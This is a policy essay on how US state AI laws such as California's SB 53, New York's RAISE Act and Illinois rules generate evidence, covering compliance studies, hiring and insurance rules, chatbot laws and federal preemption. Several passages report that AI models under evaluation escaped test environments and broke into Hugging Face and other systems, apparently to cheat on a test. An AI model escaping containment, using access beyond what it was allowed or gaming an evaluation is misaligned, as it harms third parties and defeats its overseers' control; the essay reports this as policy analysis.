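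Developers send other information in confidence to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They must also summarize their assessments of the risks of using their own models internally, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that what counts as a violation is legally unclear.

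New York and Illinois have much the same requirements, but the differences affect what anyone can learn from them. The table draws on *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Required | Required | Required |
| Incident reports to the state | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | 72 hours | Required |
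| Whistleblower protection | Yes | No | Yes |
| Outside audit | Optional | Optional | Required every year from 2028 |
| Earliest evidence | Plans since January 2026, state summaries from 2027 | After the law takes effect in January 2027 | First audits in 2028 |

The public can read the safety plans but not the reports sent to California's emergency office. Those reports are exempt from the state's public records law, though officials may share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2025). From 2027, the state must publish yearly summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports, without names, according to ObjectSecurity, a security company.

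Supporters across the political spectrum defend SB 53 as a way to collect evidence before anyone writes stricter rules. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a government that acts early may lock in a useless policy, and one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. In *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the free-market Reason Foundation also values the law's reporting rules as a source of information for later laws. AEI, a conservative think tank, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

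Researchers cannot learn whether these laws make AI safer by comparing states, because a developer does not train one model for California and a riskier one for Nevada. They can compare a company with its own past, but AI capabilities changed so much during 2026 that a before-and-after comparison proves little. They can also compare large developers with those below the revenue threshold, but the smaller ones are younger and have fewer staff, which could also explain any differences. The Illinois audits may help more, because from 2028 an outsider will check the same companies that describe their own practices to California. Researchers can use any gap between the two accounts to judge how far to trust self-reporting.

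### SB 53's first year

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) is the closest thing to a study of compliance. Zhu collected every available public version of twelve developers' safety frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. For each important change, Zhu checked whether the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, showed that the commitment had changed and in which direction. Where companies had published an account, 64 percent of the changes were not disclosed to this standard. The figure was 30 percent when a general mention of the type of commitment counted as disclosure.

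Three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Companies left 70 percent of the weakenings unidentified, compared with 52 percent of the strengthenings. Zhu does not infer that companies meant to hide anything, since the people who write changelogs may be proudest of what they added.

The share of unidentified changes was 60 percent in the three revisions before SB 53 took effect and 67 percent in the five after it. That difference could be due to chance, and eight revisions are too few to establish the law's effect. A likely reason for the lack of improvement is that SB 53 requires a company to explain why it changed its framework but not to list what changed. Zhu proposes requiring companies to list each material change. If he is right, a simple amendment would fix the problem, and legislators drafting a national law could include the requirement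 from the start.

A serious limitation of the study is that AI models did the first round of coding and all the independent checks, and the only human coder, Zhu, had also written the coding rules. The checks agreed well on whether a commitment had changed, but less well on whether the company had fully or only partly announced it. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the general finding.

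Some of Zhu's details bear on whether outsiders can check compliance. xAI made 44 material changes in a revision between December 2025 and June 2026 and published no account of it. That does not establish a violation, since a company may keep its legally binding text in a separate document. Anthropic does so, and says its Frontier Compliance Framework is the text that meets SB 53's publication duty. According to Zhu, that document's changelog covers four versions, but Anthropic has withdrawn the first three, so outsiders cannot compare them with the current one.

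SB 53's reporting rules faced their first hard test in July 2026, when two models that OpenAI was evaluating escaped a secure environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, apparently to find information to help them cheat on a test. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later. None of these incidents triggered the law's disclosure rules, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The state said that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Most incidents the law defines involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, so an escape that hurts nobody can easily fall outside those definitions.

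The state's first yearly summary could therefore leave out the year's most alarming events. But legislators learned within eight months, without a comparison group, that the threshold was too high. OpenAI, which had lobbied against the bill in 2025, asked California in August to make developers monitor models during training and testing for attempts to get past a third party's security. An expert quoted in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) suggested that stricter rules might also help the company by raising its competitors' costs, but the gap in the law exists whatever OpenAI's motive.

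The public would have heard of the break-in without SB 53, because OpenAI disclosed it voluntarily. But without the law, nobody would have known how its reporting rule worked in practice, and Congress could have copied the same threshold into a national law and discovered the problem only after the next incident.

The main unknown is whether companies do what their frameworks promise. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants stricter rules, argued in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to check this, so enforcement depends on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. California's two auditing laws of September 2026 partly address this problem, but the state has until 2029 to set up its register of auditors.

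### Hiring, insurance and chatbots

New York City's Local Law 144 is the best-studied local AI rule, and most of the evidence so far is about compliance. Since July 2023, employers that use automated tools to screen job candidates have had to commission a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor and post a summary online. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found 18 audit summaries. The other 373 were not necessarily breaking the law, which applies only to tools that greatly influence a decision. Each employer judges whether its own tool does, so an outsider cannot tell an exempt employer from one that is ignoring the rule.

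In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that city officials had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors checked the same companies and found at least 17 possible problems. A study using New York City to estimate whether bias audits reduce discrimination would therefore mostly have measured the effects of weak enforcement.

Colorado's original AI Act would have tested a different design, in which the attorney general enforced a duty to assess the effects of automated decisions, but the legislature removed that duty before it took effect. California's new workplace laws require employers to disclose when an AI system has caused a mass layoff, according to *Newsom Signs First-in-the-Nation AI Worker and Consumer Protections* (2026). Those disclosures will give economists some evidence about job losses, though employers have reasons to attribute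 layoffs to other causes.

Health insurance may offer the best conditions for studying state AI rules. Several states require a human clinician to make the final decision before an insurer refuses to pay for care on medical grounds. Their laws took effect at different times: California's in January 2025, Texas's in September 2025, Maryland's in October 2025, Nebraska's in January 2026 and Arizona's in July 2026. The group includes both Republican and Democratic states, so party differences would be less likely to distort a comparison.

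Each state also has a comparison group. Federal law largely prevents states from regulating health plans in which the employer pays the medical claims itself, and these plans cover most workers with job-based insurance. If refusals fell in the plans a state regulates but not in the others, the human-review rule would be a plausible cause. But the same insurance companies often process claims for both types of plan and may apply one procedure to everybody, which would make the rule look less effective than it is. Researchers would also need records of refusals and appeals, which states define and collect in different ways.

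Enough states have companion chatbot laws to compare them with states that don't. Under the same assumptions as in the breach-law example, comparing the sixteen states that had one by July 2026 with the other 34 could reliably detect an effect of about 8.5 percent. Utah would have been the seventeenth, but its bill failed by three votes in the state Senate after passing the House 68 to 1, according to KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm*.

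Deciding what to measure is difficult. Even a law that prevented every suicide linked to a chatbot would probably not reduce a state's youth suicide rate by 8.5 percent, because suicide has many other causes. Researchers could get an answer sooner by opening test accounts in different states, sending the same messages about self-harm and comparing the replies. If the replies were identical everywhere, either the laws had changed nothing or companies had adopted one protocol nationwide. Replies collected before the laws took effect would help distinguish between these explanations.

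From July 2027, California will also collect data directly from companion chatbot operators, which must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how often they referred users to crisis services. A rise in referrals could mean that more users were in distress or that the systems had become better at detecting it, so interpreting the figures will require other evidence. Most of the new laws are so recent that estimates of their effect on children's health are unlikely before 2028. The first published estimate of the effect of data breach laws came eight years after California's law took effect.

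### Trials under supervision

Utah's Learning Lab, created under a 2024 law, tests AI products before legislators settle the rules for them. Participating companies can try an AI system in a sensitive field such as health care while the state observes. In return, they get a record that they acted in good faith under state guidance, a safe harbor that can protect them from penalties. KSL reports that the 2026 legislative session left the lab intact, although the White House opposed the state's frontier AI bill.

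A prescription pilot that began on October 5, 2026 illustrates the method. Becker's Hospital Review reported that Utah is letting an AI system from Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients and reviews the system's decisions afterward for the next 400. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

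Having a doctor judge each decision produces evidence that a comparison of states can't. A common error would appear within weeks, but a rare one could be missed. If doctors find no serious mistake among 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Even 500 patients without a serious mistake would rule out only rates above about 0.6 percent. If a million people used the product, a 0.6 percent rate would mean serious mistakes for 6,000 of them.

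Participation is also voluntary, and a company that doubts its product has little reason to let the state monitor it. Public accounts of Utah's trials mostly describe their terms, not their results, so it is too early to say whether the trials have improved any rule. Texas opened a similar program in 2026 that requires participants to report quarterly on their systems' performance, which may give legislators data to compare.

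Such trials also depend on state rules. A company accepts supervision because the state can offer relief from a penalty or a licensing requirement. If the federal government removed the state rules, companies would lose their main reason to take part.

### The value of knowing first

A simple example with invented numbers can put a value on this kind of evidence. Suppose a national AI safety measure costs 1 unit a year and has a 40 percent chance of working. If it works, it is worth 3 units a year, and if not, it is worth nothing.

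If Congress adopts the measure without knowing whether it works, the expected gain is 0.4 × 3 − 1 = 0.2 a year. If state trials settle the question first, Congress adopts the measure only if it works. There is a 40 percent chance of that, and the gain would be 3 − 1 = 2 a year, so the expected gain is 0.8. The evidence is therefore worth up to 0.6 a year, three times the expected gain from adopting the measure without it.

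If federal threats cut the chance of getting that evidence from 60 to 30 percent, the expected loss is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 a year. The loss depends heavily on how uncertain legislators were initially.

| Chance that the measure works | Best result without evidence | Result with evidence | Value of the evidence | Expected loss from threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 (do not adopt) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
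| 40% | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| 70% | 1.1 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| 90% | 1.7 | 1.8 | 0.1 | 0.03 |

Evidence adds little when nearly everybody already knows the answer, so a litigation threat that stops a state from testing an obviously bad idea does almost no harm. Outside audits of frontier developers and bias audits of hiring software are probably closer to the table's middle rows, since informed people disagree about whether they work.

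Real studies are also less conclusive than the example assumes. If a study gave the right answer 80 percent of the time, whether or not the measure works, Congress would sometimes adopt a useless measure or reject a good one. The expected gain with evidence would fall from 0.8 to 0.52, so the evidence would be worth 0.32, and the loss from threats would be about 0.1 a year.

If Congress waits a year for evidence, it gives up the 0.2 it could have expected from adopting the measure at once. On these numbers, better decisions would make up for that in about four months, but a delay of several years would be harder to justify if the danger were growing.

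The fall from 60 to 30 percent is the least certain input. For frontier rules, the real fall is probably small because California, New York and Illinois have kept their laws. The loss there was in variety, since Utah's bill would have required plans for protecting children as well as for catastrophic risks, a combination that SB 53 lacks. Threats could do more damage to the evidence on automated-decision laws, where few states are still willing to try strict duties, but industry lobbying and doubts within the states had reduced the number of such laws before the federal government intervened.

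### The case for one national rule

Advocates of a single national rule can argue that even good experiments cost too much when companies must obey all of them at once. The best-known estimates of that cost come from privacy laws. Economists working for California's justice department estimated in 2019 that companies would initially spend up to $55 billion to comply with the state's privacy law. They multiplied the number of affected companies by an assumed cost for each, from $50,000 for companies with fewer than 20 employees to $2 million for those with more than 500. Under those assumptions, a company with ten employees would pay $5,000 per employee, while one with 5,000 employees would pay $400 per employee.

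The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that favors a national law, estimated in 2022 that fifty different state privacy laws could cost out-of-state businesses between $98 billion and $112 billion a year. Only 24 states have a comprehensive privacy law, and most of those laws resemble Virginia's, so there is less of a patchwork than the estimate assumed.

Frontier laws are even more alike, and they exempt small companies from their main duties. There seems to be no estimate of SB 53's cost with a stated method. OpenAI said publicly that its new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research," but it adopted them after its models escaped, and SB 53 did not require them. The cost argument is stronger for laws on automated decisions and chatbots, which can apply to start-ups with customers in many states.

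State laws rarely impose contradictory duties. A developer that must report an incident to New York within 72 hours and to California within 15 days can satisfy both by reporting within 72 hours. Differences in who may audit a developer could cause more trouble. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed California's auditing laws because they would create a separate state system while national and international standards were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Its concern is reasonable. Illinois will require audits from 2028, a year before California has to finish its register of auditors, so a developer could hire an auditor for Illinois whom California later declines to register.

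The argument for uniform rules is strongest on national security, at least for frontier models. To judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, a tester may need classified knowledge that state officials don't have. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements to evaluate models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before their release, according to CSIS. Incident reports can also describe software weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet, and each additional state agency that stores them is another target for spies. California can share its reports with the federal government, but that doesn't reduce the number of places that hold them.

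A federal regulator might produce better evidence than the states. It could apply one definition of an incident to every developer, order audits and see the confidential results for the whole industry. For local rules, it could randomly choose which states started first, which would be a fairer test than waiting for legislatures to act for political reasons. Random assignment would work less well for frontier rules. If the regulator split the twelve developers in Zhu's study into two equal groups, it could reliably detect only an effect more than 1.5 times the normal variation between companies.

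These advantages depend on federal duties, so a law that only removed state rules would have none of them. The draft Great American AI Act would require outside audits, but Trump's order calls for a national standard that is "minimally burdensome." A mistake in a uniform rule also affects every state. If Congress had adopted SB 53's incident threshold for the whole country and barred states from setting their own, California could not now try a lower one.

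CSIS suggests using the states' results to write the national law. The states have already narrowed the options. Requirements to publish safety frameworks became law, and proposals such as requiring the ability to shut a model down failed. This shows what legislators and companies would accept, but they may accept a rule because it changes very little. Finding out whether the surviving laws improve safety would require enforcing them for some time before Congress replaced them.

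*Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026) suggests that a national standard may emerge without Congress. Developers are likely to follow the strictest common rules wherever their customers live, as many companies did with Europe's privacy law. If so, the three state laws would already provide much of the uniformity that companies want, although voters in the other 47 states had no say in them.

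### Substitutes for state evidence

The European Union has stronger powers over frontier developers than any state. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI, which had both disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

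Those investigations could reveal how the escapes happened and whether the companies followed their own safety procedures, which California's reporting rules failed to capture. Some lawyers argue, however, that the EU law's research exemption covers this kind of testing. Zhu also points out that companies that signed the EU's code of practice must send regulators each new version of their framework, with a changelog, within five business days. Regulators could use these to measure how openly every signatory reports its changes, but they don't have to publish what they find.

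Europe is a poor guide to some other questions. The EU's rules apply to all 27 member countries, so researchers can't compare countries inside the EU that have the rules with ones that don't. European results for hiring or health insurance also wouldn't transfer easily to the United States, where employment law and the way people pay for medical care are very different.

The White House has begun its own program of outside checks. On September 29, 2026, companies signed voluntary commitments with Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. On December 3, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters. Minimum standards for companies' internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, so the first auditors may start work before they know what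 to measure the companies against.

If the auditors get real access, they could produce evidence of whether developers keep the promises in their frameworks, a year before the first Illinois audits. SB 53 does not provide that evidence. But the accord is voluntary, so companies can leave it, and they choose and presumably pay their own auditors. It is still unclear whether the public or the states will see the findings. The administration has promised to minimize regulation, which gives it less reason to publicize findings that would support new rules.

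Developers' voluntary reports have sometimes been faster than official ones. OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face break-in when no law forced it to, and Anthropic and Meta followed. But relying on voluntary reports has a weakness, since Zhu found that companies identified their weakened commitments less often than their strengthened ones. Voluntary reports also reveal least about the companies that publish least, which California's emergency office gives as a reason for making reporting mandatory.

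| Source | What it could reveal | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| EU enforcement | Causes of serious incidents; changes to safety frameworks | Effects of U.S. rules; anything regulators keep confidential |
| White House accord | Whether six companies follow their internal controls | Companies that did not sign; findings that nobody publishes |
| Voluntary reports | Incidents and test results that a company chooses to share | Weakened commitments; the least open companies |
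| State laws | Effects on hiring, insurance and children; whether different duties work differently | Classified risks; rare disasters |

A disaster that kills dozens of people may never happen, or may happen only once, and either outcome would provide little evidence about which safety rules had worked or failed. None of the sources in the table can solve this problem. For catastrophic risks, a few years of regulation can at most provide evidence about warning signs, such as escapes during testing and broken promises, and about whether the people responsible for noticing them did so.

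The substitutes therefore cover frontier developers well, since California, Brussels and the White House all watch the same few companies. They offer much less to a job applicant whom a program has rejected or a patient whose insurer refuses to pay. Neither the accord nor the developers' own reports measure what happens to these people, and the states are the only American governments now testing rules designed to protect them.
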